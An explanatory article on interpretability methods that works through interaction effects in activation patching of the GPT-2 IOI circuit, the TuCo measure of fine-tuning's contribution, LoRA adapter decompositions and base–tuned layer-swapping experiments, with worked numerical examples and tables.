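Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs. Both PIE and NIE measure the effect of moving the stream by δ_M, but NIE starts from a stream that δ_B has already shifted. The two scores can differ only if that shift changes the slope of Ψ, and second derivatives measure changes in slope.

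As an invented scalar example of the formula, suppose the corrupted stream is 0, the clean component adds 2, the clean bypass adds 1, and Ψ(z) = 4z − z²/2.

| Run | Stream z | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with the clean component | 2 | 6 |
| Clean, with the corrupted component | 1 | 3.5 |
| Clean | 3 | 7.5 |

PIE is 6, NIE is 7.5 − 3.5 = 4, and INT is −2. The second derivative of Ψ is −1 everywhere, so the formula also gives 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2. If both changes were a tenth as large, INT would be −0.02 and PIE would be 0.78, so the interaction would shrink from a third of PIE to less than 3% of it.

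The interaction is exactly zero if either the component or its bypass doesn't change between the prompts. It is also exactly zero if the effects of the two changes are additive, as they are when Ψ is linear over the parallelogram. With Ψ(z) = 4z, for example, PIE and NIE would both be 8.

The formula explains when to expect a small interaction, but bounds calculated from the weights may be too loose to confirm it. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives such a bound on the curvature of one normalisation step and MLP layer. The bound held in all 1,200 samples from small trained transformers, but it was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature observed. Running the model in all four combinations is simpler and gives INT directly.

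Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for every attention head in several models and compared the ranking of heads by average NIE with the ranking by average PIE. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores put the heads in the same order.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
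| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, first year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than, first year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree best when the prompts are most alike, as the formula predicts. The lowest correlations may exaggerate the problem, because every head counts equally in them, including any with scores so close to zero that their order hardly matters. But in the IOI circuit, heads with large effects also change rank.

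Some benchmarks contain almost no interaction. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know in advance how the resulting networks work. It stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so patching one variable rarely changes how later layers use another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component or input in 99 of 129 such programs. A method for finding circuits can therefore do well on compiled programs without handling the interactions that occur in trained language models.

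### What each score misses in the IOI circuit

For the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of sentences, with three unrelated names in each corrupted sentence. The table gives average scores for some of the 26 circuit heads, with each head's rank among all 144 heads in parentheses.

| Head | Class | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
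| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
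| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the highest PIE of any head. Inserting its clean output into a sentence about Alice and Bob raises the score of "John" relative to "Mary" by 2.575. Replacing that output in the original sentence lowers the relative score by only 0.294, because the rest of the network makes up for most of the loss. For head 9.6, the two scores have opposite signs, so a search that used only noising would classify this head, one of the three name movers, as harmful. Heimersheim and Nanda expected a head with backups to remain visible under noising, since backups usually recover only part of its effect, but that expectation fails for head 9.6.

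Heads early in the circuit show the reverse pattern. Head 3.0 detects that "Mary" occurs twice, but inserting this signal into the corrupted run has no effect. The signal can redirect the name movers' attention, but the corrupted run contains neither "John" nor "Mary" for them to copy. In the clean run, the same signal contributes 0.544, so nearly all of the head's NIE is interaction.

Of the circuit's 26 heads, 19 are in the top 26 by NIE and 14 are in the top 26 by PIE. The NIE list includes all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, but the PIE list includes only one of them, head 5.5. The PIE list has more of the name movers (all three, compared with two) and more of the eight backups (seven, compared with four). Together, the lists contain 23 of the 26 heads. The other three (10.7, 11.10 and 11.2) lower the right name's score under both measures, so they come last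 when heads are ranked from highest to lowest. Ranking by the absolute value of NIE would put all three in the top 14.

Choosing more similar prompts brings the scores closer together but does not solve the problem, because two scores can agree when both miss the same component. With swapped names, the NIE and PIE rankings nearly agree, but the NIE ranking leaves all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted names are unrelated.

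PIE also varies so much across sentence pairs that, for 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Why single scores do not predict joint effects

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then treat the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. Let Y(C) be the output on the clean prompt when every component in the set C takes its output from the corrupted prompt, and let Y(∅) be the normal clean output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

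Y(∅) − Y(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ xINT(T)

The first sum runs over the components in C, and the second over every subset T with at least two members. The cross-interaction xINT is

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

where this sum runs over every subset R of T, including the empty set and T itself. For two components, it reduces to

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

This is how much either component's NIE changes once a researcher has also patched the other. INT instead describes how one component interacts with its whole bypass when the prompt changes.

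Measuring components individually and in pairs may miss higher-order interactions. Suppose any one of three components can produce an output of 1 on its own. Corrupting one or two of them changes nothing, so every NIE and every pairwise cross-interaction is zero. Corrupting all three lowers the output to 0. The entire effect comes from the three-way interaction, which no experiment on only one or two components can detect.

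For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the sums work out as follows:

- pure indirect effects: 3.51
- each head's own interaction with its bypass: 2.15
- cross-interactions among the heads: −0.91
- effect of patching all 26 together: 4.75

The last interaction figure is the remainder after subtracting the others, and it is the net result of 67 million subsets. It is modest because larger terms cancel. For example, when the three name movers are corrupted, the NIE of negative head 10.7 goes from −1.25 to 0.27, a cross-interaction of 1.52, so the head raises the right name's score instead of lowering it.

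Corrupting the outputs of all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by corrupting only the 26 circuit heads. The drop was also smaller in 860 of the 1,000 individual sentence pairs. This happens because the other 118 heads push towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted. Corrupting them as well therefore raises the logit difference by 1.08, whereas corrupting them with the circuit intact lowers it by 1.44. Their cross-interaction with the circuit is −2.52.

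This also affects the usual test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside it. In the IOI experiment, the resulting loss of 1.44 is a noising score for a set of 118 heads, so it contains all their interactions. It does not measure how much those heads contribute under other conditions.

### Reporting the interaction

Ranking by PIE removes the interaction from the scores, but misses most of the early circuit. Closely matched prompts make the interaction small, but can hide the same early heads. Accounting for every combination of components would take far too many runs in a modern model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring INT and reporting it as a finding about how the network works.

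They take this view from epidemiology. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that such an interaction can correspond to a recognisable biological process. In one of their simplified examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues, because otherwise it heals. High radiation exposure, by contrast, damages the gonads permanently, so the damage can cause infertility even after the exposure ends.

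The clownfish example is closer to the case of a component that depends on a base model. Clownfish are all born male, and one male in a group becomes female. The group of males is the cause, the female is the mediator, and offspring are the outcome. Neither the males alone nor the female alone can produce offspring, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both zero and the whole effect is interaction. Discarding the interaction term as a nuisance would leave the offspring unexplained. Head 3.0 follows the same pattern, with a PIE of 0.000 and an INT of 0.544.

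In the IOI circuit, the signs of PIE and INT separate three broad groups:

- Name movers and most backups have a positive PIE and a negative INT.
- Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have a PIE near zero and a positive INT.
- Negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT.

S-inhibition heads mostly resemble the second group but have a somewhat larger PIE. These patterns are easy to interpret because Wang and colleagues had already established what the heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when functions are spread across many components, INT will mix several relationships and be harder to interpret.

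Even in this circuit, the sign of a head's INT does not show which components it interacts with. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT, but the S-inhibition heads' cross-interactions are all negative with induction, duplicate token and previous token heads and all positive with negative name movers. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have the negative INT expected of backups, but their effects barely change when the name movers are corrupted. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31.

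An INT near zero also does not show that a head works independently. Head 11.2 has an INT of 0.002, but corrupting the name movers changes its NIE from −0.36 to 0.24. Head 11.10 has an INT of 0.021, but its harmful effect halves when S-inhibition head 8.6 is corrupted. A small INT is therefore weak evidence that a single score is safe to use, though a large one is still a good reason to distrust the score.

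*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up meant to include interactions in the scores without testing every combination. Its method patches random sets of components while holding some later components, called witnesses (unrelated to recanting witnesses), at their values from before the intervention. Holding a backup component fixed prevents it from compensating for the patched ones. The score is an average over many choices of sets and witnesses.

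| Group in the IOI circuit | NIE alone | NIE averaged over sets and witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The averaged score restores the expected order, with the name movers ahead of their backups. But it no longer predicts the effect of removing the name movers when the rest of the network can respond. The correct figure for that effect is 0.14.

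Because sampling enough sets is slow in large models, *Slaying the Hydra* also introduces a method that learns which sets to test. On five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the components it ranked highest reduced task performance more than removing those chosen by gradient-based methods, and the damage was more specific to that task. The method did at least as well as exact noising of single heads. The contribution of the witnesses themselves varies by model.

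### Patching and zero ablation on the same circuit

Noising and denoising differ because of interaction. Patching and zero ablation can disagree even without interaction, because they replace the component's output with different values. Khemais proves this for a network in which each component simply adds to a score whose sign determines the decision. Denoising changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, while zero ablation changes it by the component's entire contribution on one prompt, and neither change bounds the other.

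In the simplest version of Khemais's example, two components each contribute 1 on the clean prompt and −½ on the corrupted one, so the scores are 2 and −1.

| Change to one component on the corrupted prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Clean output inserted | 0.5 |
| Output set to zero | −0.5 |

Patching either component reverses the decision, but zero-ablating either one does not. Someone who used only patching would conclude that each component controls the decision, and someone who used only zero ablation would conclude that neither does. No other component has compensated, and INT is zero because the score is a plain sum.

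Khemais also compared the two interventions in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The test used five pairs of IOI sentences, with the giver and recipient swapped within each pair. For each pair, Khemais searched the model's 364 attention heads and MLP layers for up to six whose clean outputs, inserted together into the corrupted run, best restored the clean score. Khemais then set the outputs of the same components to zero in the clean run. In the table, a recovery of 1 means that patching fully restored the clean score, and the gap is the absolute difference between recovery and the effect of zero ablation.

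| Names | Recovery by patching | Gap between patching and ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 |

The two interventions disagreed in all five cases. But the gap does not measure INT, because the comparison changes both the prompt the model runs on and the value that replaces each output. Khemais's theory does not predict how large the gap should be, and five sentence pairs in one model are not enough to show how large it usually is.

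The sentences about Anna and Mike illustrate the disagreement. Inserting the clean outputs of six components into another run fully restored the clean score. But when Khemais set those six components to zero on both prompts, 76% of the original difference between the two scores remained, so the model could still largely distinguish the two sentences without them.

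## Splitting a fine-tuned model's computation into a base part and a tuned part

When the component is the fine-tuning itself, a researcher can compare the base model and the fine-tuned model on one prompt, instead of one model on two prompts. Nuti and colleagues wanted to measure in more detail how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response within the fine-tuned model's own run. Their method, Tuning Contribution (TuCo), splits each layer's output into a base part and a tuned part. The two parts always add up exactly to the layer's output, but the base part also contains effects of the fine-tuning.

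### TuCo layer by layer

TuCo requires the weights of both models. In this method, a layer is a whole block, meaning an attention layer and the MLP layer after it. A researcher runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt and does the following at each layer l:

1. Take xₗ, the fine-tuned model's current residual stream.
2. Feed xₗ to layer l of the base model. Its output is the base part, Pₗ = f_base(xₗ, l).
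3. Feed xₗ to layer l of the fine-tuned model and subtract the base part. The remainder is the tuned part, Tₗ = f_tuned(xₗ, l) − Pₗ.
4. Add both parts to the stream, so that xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Pₗ + Tₗ, and move to the next layer.

Along the way, the researcher keeps a running sum of each part at the last token, where the model predicts what comes next. After the last layer,

TuCo = ‖ΣT‖ / (‖ΣP‖ + ‖ΣT‖)

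where ‖·‖ is the size of a vector, measured by adding the absolute values of its entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and Nuti and colleagues read it as a percentage. The calculation costs about as much as running the model twice.

The idea comes from an idealised picture in which fine-tuning leaves the base model's circuits unchanged and adds new ones beside them. In that picture, Pₗ is the output of the old circuits and Tₗ is the output of the new ones, and we can compute both without identifying the circuits. Even if the picture is wrong, the final state of any fine-tuned transformer equals x₀ + ΣP + ΣT exactly, because step 3 defines the tuned part as whatever is left over.

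An invented two-layer network illustrates the calculation. Its stream is a single number that starts at 1. In the base model, layer 1 adds 1 to the stream and layer 2 adds the square of its input. Fine-tuning attaches an adapter to layer 1 that adds another 1, and leaves layer 2 unchanged.

| | Layer 1 adds | Stream after layer 1 | Layer 2 adds | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
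| Fine-tuned model | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Base part of the fine-tuned run | 1 | | 9 | |
| Tuned part of the fine-tuned run | 1 | | 0 | |

The base parts sum to 10 and the tuned parts to 1. Adding both to the initial 1 gives the final 12. TuCo is 1/(10 + 1), or about 9%.

### The bound on the distance between the two models

Nuti and colleagues justify comparing the sizes of the two sums with a theorem. Let βₗ be the ratio in the definition of TuCo, calculated from the running sums after l layers and over all tokens, and let β be its largest value at any depth. Then

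‖x_L(tuned) − x_L(base)‖ ≤ L · M · (1 + B)ᴸ · β / (1 − β)

The left side is the distance between the final states of the two models on the same prompt. L is the number of layers, M is the largest output any base layer can produce, and B limits how strongly a base layer reacts to a change in its input. The proof follows the gap between the two runs through the network:

1. The gap grows at each layer for two reasons. The fine-tuned layer adds its tuned part, and the base layer responds differently to the two streams. The second effect is at most B times the existing gap.
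2. Over L layers, these responses can multiply the accumulated tuned part by at most (1 + B)ᴸ.
3. By the definition of β, the accumulated tuned part is at most β/(1 − β) times the accumulated base part, which cannot exceed L · M.

The two models therefore end in similar states if the tuned part stays small relative to the base part at every depth. The guarantee is weak unless β is tiny, because the factor (1 + B)ᴸ alone is over 400,000 in a model with 32 layers and B = 0.5.

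The theorem also doesn't cover TuCo, which uses the ratio only at the last token after the last layer. Nuti and colleagues chose the final ratio so that the shares of fine-tuning and pretraining would sum to 100%. In their example, the tuned parts of four successive layers are h, −h/2, 0 and 0, and the base parts are 0, 0, h and −h/2. Both sets sum to h/2, so TuCo is 50%, which they consider the sensible answer. But the base part is still zero after two layers, so β is 1 and the bound is infinite.

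The paper argues that the two parts add the same vectors in a different order, but order matters in a network because each layer's output depends on what earlier layers added. Suppose fine-tuning also makes layer 2 of the invented network subtract 1. The tuned parts are then 1 and −1, so TuCo is zero, yet the fine-tuned model ends at 11 and the base model at 6.

### Scaling the tuned part

To test whether the tuned part matters for behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α at every layer:

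xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Pₗ + αTₗ

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The researchers tried seven values of α from 0.75 to 1.25 on nine models with up to 13 billion parameters. The tests covered 23 behaviours, such as political views, religious beliefs and personality traits, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each. They chose α using four fifths of the questions and measured agreement with the behaviour on the rest.

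Choosing α to strengthen a behaviour raised agreement in every model, by an average of 1.55 to 5.18 percentage points, while choosing it to weaken a behaviour lowered agreement by 2.80 to 25.24 points. The same procedure produced statistically significant improvements on 71% of the subjects in the knowledge test MMLU.

This is good evidence that the tuned part affects behaviour, because the experiment changes that part directly and lets every later layer recompute. It is weaker evidence about the ratio, because the same α could have very different effects on two prompts with the same TuCo, and the experiment does not check for this.

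In a second test, Nuti and colleagues calculated TuCo for short excerpts of web pages, which resemble pretraining data, and for conversations with an assistant, which resemble fine-tuning data. They used the AUC to measure how well TuCo separated the two. Here, the AUC is the probability that a random conversation has a higher TuCo than a random excerpt. The AUC was at least 0.89 in eight of the nine models and 0.63 in the ninth, a version of Gemma called Zephyr. In most of the models they tested, TuCo was also lower on adversarial prompts, especially those that succeeded.

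These results show that TuCo responds to differences that plausibly involve fine-tuning, but not that its percentages are correct, since any quantity that is reliably higher for conversations would also separate the two kinds of text.

### What the base part contains

In the invented network, the base model's layers add 1 + 4 = 5 when it runs by itself. TuCo assigns 10 to the base part of the fine-tuned run. The extra 5 appears only because the adapter changed the input to layer 2 from 2 to 3, which made the unchanged layer add 9 instead of 4.

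At any layer after the first, the "base part" is what the base weights compute from a state that earlier tuned layers may already have changed. The tuned part also depends on the base, because adapters act on activations that the base layers produce.

Nuti and colleagues compare TuCo with a simpler measure, OutputCo, which ignores the intermediate layers:

OutputCo = ‖x_L(tuned) − x_L(base)‖ / (‖x_L(base)‖ + ‖x_L(tuned) − x_L(base)‖)

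For the invented network, OutputCo is 6/(6 + 6), or 50%, compared with 9% for TuCo. The fine-tuned model ends 6 higher than the base model. The adapter adds 1 of this by itself, and the other 5 are an interaction because they require both the adapter's output and layer 2. The interaction counts toward the base part in TuCo and toward fine-tuning in OutputCo.

The two measures differ only in how finely they divide the network. Nuti and colleagues note that OutputCo is a variant of TuCo that treats the entire model as one layer. TuCo divides the model into blocks, so if fine-tuning changes an attention layer, the response to that change counts as tuned in the same block's MLP layer but as base in the next block. Splitting each block into its attention and MLP layers would move the MLP layer's response to the base part too, even though the model would be the same.

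Nuti and colleagues prefer TuCo because OutputCo can miss changes inside the network. They give an example with two layers and a stream that starts at zero:

| | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | h | h | 2h |
| Fine-tuned model, base part | h | 2h | |
| Fine-tuned model, tuned part | h | −2h | |
| Fine-tuned model, total | 2h | 0 | 2h |

Both models end at 2h, so OutputCo is zero, although fine-tuning changed what each layer does. TuCo is 25%, because the base parts sum to 3h and the tuned parts to −h. The example supports the paper's point about OutputCo. It also shows the weakness of the split, because layer 2's base part is 2h in the fine-tuned run, but the layer adds only h in the base model. Because the two sums have opposite signs, 25% is not a share of the final state in any ordinary sense.

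The measures also diverge in real models. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a series of questions that were each answered "No", followed by a question about whether it would rain. As they added examples, TuCo at first rose while OutputCo fell. They interpret the rise as growing activity in the fine-tuned circuits that is not visible in the final state. Another possibility is that the base layers responded differently to the tuned changes, which would also affect the two measures differently. Neither measure can distinguish these explanations, because each assigns the base layers' response to the base or tuned part by definition. Distinguishing them would require comparing all four combinations of early and late layers from the two models, which can be done by swapping layers between them.

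TuCo's restriction to the last token adds to the problem, because when a base attention layer copies a changed state from an earlier token to the last one, TuCo counts the copy as base. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured how much adapters do at earlier positions by switching them off at selected tokens in 18 language models. On classification prompts, an adapter active everywhere except the last token kept 68% to 100% of its accuracy gain, depending on the model.

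### Subtracting the base model's activations

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, tries to isolate an adapter by subtracting one complete run from another. The study trained four LoRA adapters of different ranks on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B. It ran the base model and each adapted model separately on the same text and subtracted the residual streams at six layers:

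h_Δ = h_adapted − h_base

Prasanth K equates this difference with BAx, the adapter's own output, and calls it "mechanistically clean and free of base model signal".

The two are equal at the output of the first adapted matrix, where both runs still have the same input. After that, frozen base layers process the adapter's output, and the subtraction includes what they compute from it. In the invented network, the difference after layer 1 is 3 − 2 = 1, which is what the adapter added. After layer 2 the difference is 6, of which the frozen layer added 5.

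The difference also depends on the base model's activations. In the table, the adapter's output stays at 1, and only the state that the base model supplies to layer 2 changes.

| Base state entering layer 2 | Adapter adds | Base model ends at | Adapted model ends at | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 20 | 8 |

The same adapter output gives a difference of 6 in one case and 8 in the other. In general, if the adapter adds a to a stream x and a frozen layer g follows, the difference is a + g(x + a) − g(x). The base state x cancels only if g is linear, and even then the difference includes g's response to a.

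An experiment by Gröger and colleagues shows the same effect in real models. They trained "shift adapters", which add a fixed vector after each layer, whatever the input. If subtraction isolated the adapter's contribution, the difference between the two runs would also be the same for every input, so each difference would have a cosine of 1 with the average difference. The mean cosine over nine behaviours and 18 models was 0.85. All of the variation between inputs came from the base layers, because a shift adapter's own output does not vary.

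Prasanth K found that the average length of h_Δ grew 15- to 18-fold between layers 5 and 38 of 42, and concluded that the adapter's influence on the stream amplifies with depth. But adapters in the later layers also write to the stream, so the growth mixes their output with the base model's response to earlier adapters, and the subtraction cannot separate the two.

The study then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. When SAEs trained on the base model reconstructed h_Δ, the error was larger than h_Δ itself at every layer, so a vector of zeros would have been a better reconstruction. "Delta SAEs", trained on the differences, reduced the error to between 34% and 65% of the length of h_Δ on unseen text. Prasanth K concluded that adapters create features that tools built for the base model partly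 miss.

The Delta SAEs describe the difference between the two models better than the older SAEs do. The older SAEs' failure is less informative, because they were trained on whole activations and include a fixed offset fitted to them. Their error was largest at layer 5, where the differences are smallest, as one would expect if the offset were the problem.

Prasanth K also compared the directions in the two dictionaries. For each Delta SAE direction, the best match among the base model's 16,384 directions had a cosine of about 0.071 on average. This is close to chance, because the best of 16,384 random matches in a space of 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067. The result would look the same if training had left many of the new directions near random starting values. The study compares the 0.071 with an expected value of roughly zero, which applies to a single random pair rather than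 the best of many.

An intervention can estimate how much of an adapter's effect passes through base layers. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) attached adapters only to the query, key and value matrices in the attention layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They recorded each layer's output with the adapters off. Then they ran the adapted model, replaced one layer's output with the recorded value and recomputed everything after it. On three datasets, replacing the outputs of MLP layers accounted for 62–64% of the total change in predictions, although no MLP layer had an adapter.

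These shares come from adding up the effects of separate replacements, so they don't divide the adapter's effect into independent portions. MLP layers also accounted for 56–60% in reference measurements without adapters. Still, the experiment shows that much of an adapter's effect passes through unchanged base layers.

### The constant and varying parts of a LoRA adapter

The adapter's own output is easy to obtain without subtracting two runs. A researcher records the input z(x) to each adapted matrix during the adapted run and multiplies it by the adapter's weight change, ΔW = BA. Gröger and colleagues do this and then split the result in two:

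ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

Here μ is the average of z over a set of held-out prompts. It is the same vector for every input, while z − μ varies with the input and averages to zero over those prompts. An adapter cannot run without its base model, but either of these parts can run without the other because the base model stays in place. The model can therefore run with both parts, either one, or neither, which leaves the base model alone.

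They trained rank-8 LoRAs for 26 benchmarks on 18 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks are question-answering and classification tasks. Four are traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate, and three are transformations, such as returning the last word of the input. The last two, a letter cipher and a lookup table that assigns a word to each first letter, are arbitrary rules that a model can learn only from the adapter's training data. The next table gives the share of the adapter's gain over the base model that each part kept by itself.

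| Benchmark | Constant part alone | Varying part alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 88% | 33% | 121% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% | 149% |
| Tasks | 85% | 61% | 146% |
| Letter cipher | 84% | 33% | 117% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% | 83% |

Sums other than 100% again indicate interaction. On the traits, removing the varying part loses only 12% of the gain, but adding it to the base model produces 33%, so it partly duplicates what the constant part does. The Shapley value would give 77.5% of the traits' gain to the constant part and 22.5% to the varying part. With the lookup table, 17% of the gain appears only when both parts are present.

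The scores also depend on how the researcher calculates the constant. In the main experiments, μ is the adapter's average output at the last token of the prompt, but the researchers substitute it for the adapter's output, or subtract it, at every position. The average output can be quite different at earlier positions, so subtracting μ there may introduce an error as well as remove the constant. When Gröger and colleagues used separate averages for the last token and the earlier ones, the varying part kept 84% of the gain on the tasks instead of 61%. Removing everything in the constant's direction left 75%. When they averaged over all prompt positions and used that one average throughout, the order reversed, with 70% for the constant part and 93% for the varying part, so the task results don't firmly establish which part matters more.

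Gröger and colleagues conclude from the strong results for the constant part that the base model usually already has the ability and that adaptation only activates it with a fixed shift. Their shift adapters support this, with an average accuracy of 0.746 on the 17 tasks, compared with 0.745 for the LoRAs and 0.620 for the base models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a shift adapter has about 43,000 trainable parameters and the LoRA has 9.2 million. Because the shift is identical for every input, frozen base layers must compute every difference between the answers to two inputs.

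A fixed vector can still hold new information. Shift adapters learned the lookup table about as well as LoRAs did, although nothing in pretraining determines its entries. According to Gröger and colleagues, the adapter supplies the table, which produces nothing on its own, and the base model supplies the ability to use one. When a constant vector works, it therefore shows that the input-dependent computation happens in the base model, but not that the base model already contained the answers.

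The constant part depends on the base model too. It is ΔW μ, the adapter's weights multiplied by an average activation that comes largely from the base model, so the same adapter on another base would have a different constant. The constant's effect also varies with the state it is added to. In the invented network, adding 1 raised the final state by 6 or by 8, depending on that state.

### An update's size and its effect

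TuCo and OutputCo measure the size of vectors, and Prasanth K measures the size of h_Δ. Several results show that size is a poor substitute for effect, because a larger size doesn't reliably mean a larger effect.

The clearest example comes from a further experiment, in which Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices without LoRA's limit on rank. They split the weight change into a constant and a varying part as before, and measured size by energy, the average squared length of the vectors.

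| Adapter | Constant part's share of the energy | Trait gain kept by the constant part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 LoRA | About 90% | 87% |
| No limit on rank | 95% | 69% |

Without the limit, the constant part is a larger share of the update but keeps less of the gain. In SmolLM2-1.7B, an extreme case, the constant part had 98% of the energy but kept only 2% of the gain on traits and transformations. The varying part had the remaining 2% of the energy and kept 54% of the gain.

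A LoRA's change to the hidden state can have a large constant part even without training. For trained LoRAs on the 17 tasks, the change on a given input had an average cosine of 0.91 with the mean change over all inputs. For LoRAs with random weights, the average was 0.84. This is probably because activations on different inputs share a large mean component, so multiplying them by almost any matrix gives similar results. Most of the similarity between changes is therefore not evidence of what the adapter has learned.

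Adapters of different rank give a milder example. In Prasanth K's experiments, the rank-32 adapter fitted its training data best, with a final loss of 0.99 compared with 1.10 for the rank-8 adapter. But the rank-8 adapter changed the stream more at layer 38, where its change had an average length of 345, compared with 331 for the rank-32 adapter.

The same objection applies to reading TuCo as the percentage of a response that fine-tuning caused. A tuned vector's effect on the next token depends on its direction as well as its length, so a short vector can reverse a prediction that a long one would hardly affect. Nuti and colleagues count changes that do not affect the next token because these may influence later ones. Testing whether they do requires changing the tuned part and observing the text that follows, as in the experiment with α.

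## Exchanging layers and weights between a base model and its fine-tuned version

TuCo's definition determines how to attribute the base layers' response to a change introduced by fine-tuning, but a researcher can measure that response with hybrid networks, which take some layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one.

Such hybrids run without adjustment because fine-tuning keeps the architecture and starts from the base model's weights. The residual stream has the same width in both models, and its directions largely keep their meaning. The directions did not match in the two separately pretrained CLIP models, so Rinaldi and colleagues had to reorder the neurons. If a researcher cuts both models at the same depth, either set of early layers can feed either set of late layers, which gives the two original models and two hybrids.

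All four can run because the base model's late layers replace the tuned ones when those are absent. The comparison therefore measures what the change to the late layers contributes, but it cannot show what those layers would do without a base model.

Researchers have joined parts of different networks since at least 2015, often with a learned connector between them. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from fine-tuned models into their base model. According to Loos and Eberle's summary in *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), this showed that fine-tuning can improve an entity-tracking circuit that the base model already has. Measuring an interaction also requires making the same exchange in both the base and the tuned setting.

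### The four-cell test

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, makes the exchange in both settings as follows:

1. Give both models the same prompt and let each choose its most probable next token, one at a time, until they first disagree. Call the tuned model's choice t⁺ and the base model's choice t⁻.
2. Run all four networks on the text up to that point. At the cut, the late layers receive the whole residual stream from the chosen early layers and recompute everything after it.
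3. In each network, measure Y = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻).

Write Y(early, late), with b for base layers and t for tuned ones. The effect of replacing the base late layers with tuned ones is

Δ_b = Y(b, t) − Y(b, b) when the early layers are from the base model

Δ_t = Y(t, t) − Y(t, b) when the early layers are from the tuned model

and the interaction is

C = Δ_t − Δ_b

C is the same interaction as in the two-by-two table of base and component, but the two factors are now the changes to the early and late layers. The late change works equally well on either model's states if C is zero, and better on the fine-tuned model's states if C is positive. Zhou calls C "upstream dependence", but an interaction is symmetrical, so C alone does not show which half depends on the other.

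### Late changes with and without their own early layers

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Zhou cut it at layer 19 of 32 and tested it on mathematical prompts. For comparison, Zhou ran the same test on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 prompts about conversation, formatting and safety.

| Models | Late layers' effect on base states | Late layers' effect on their own states | C |
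|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned pairs (average) | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

OpenMath2's late layers favour the tuned model's token just as strongly when their input comes from a model without the mathematical training, but the late layers of the instruction-tuned models keep only 31% of their effect when their input comes from the base model. The interaction is positive in all five pairs, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53. Because all four networks can be run, the Shapley value of the late change can be calculated from measurements alone, and it averages 1.60 logits for the instruction-tuned pairs.

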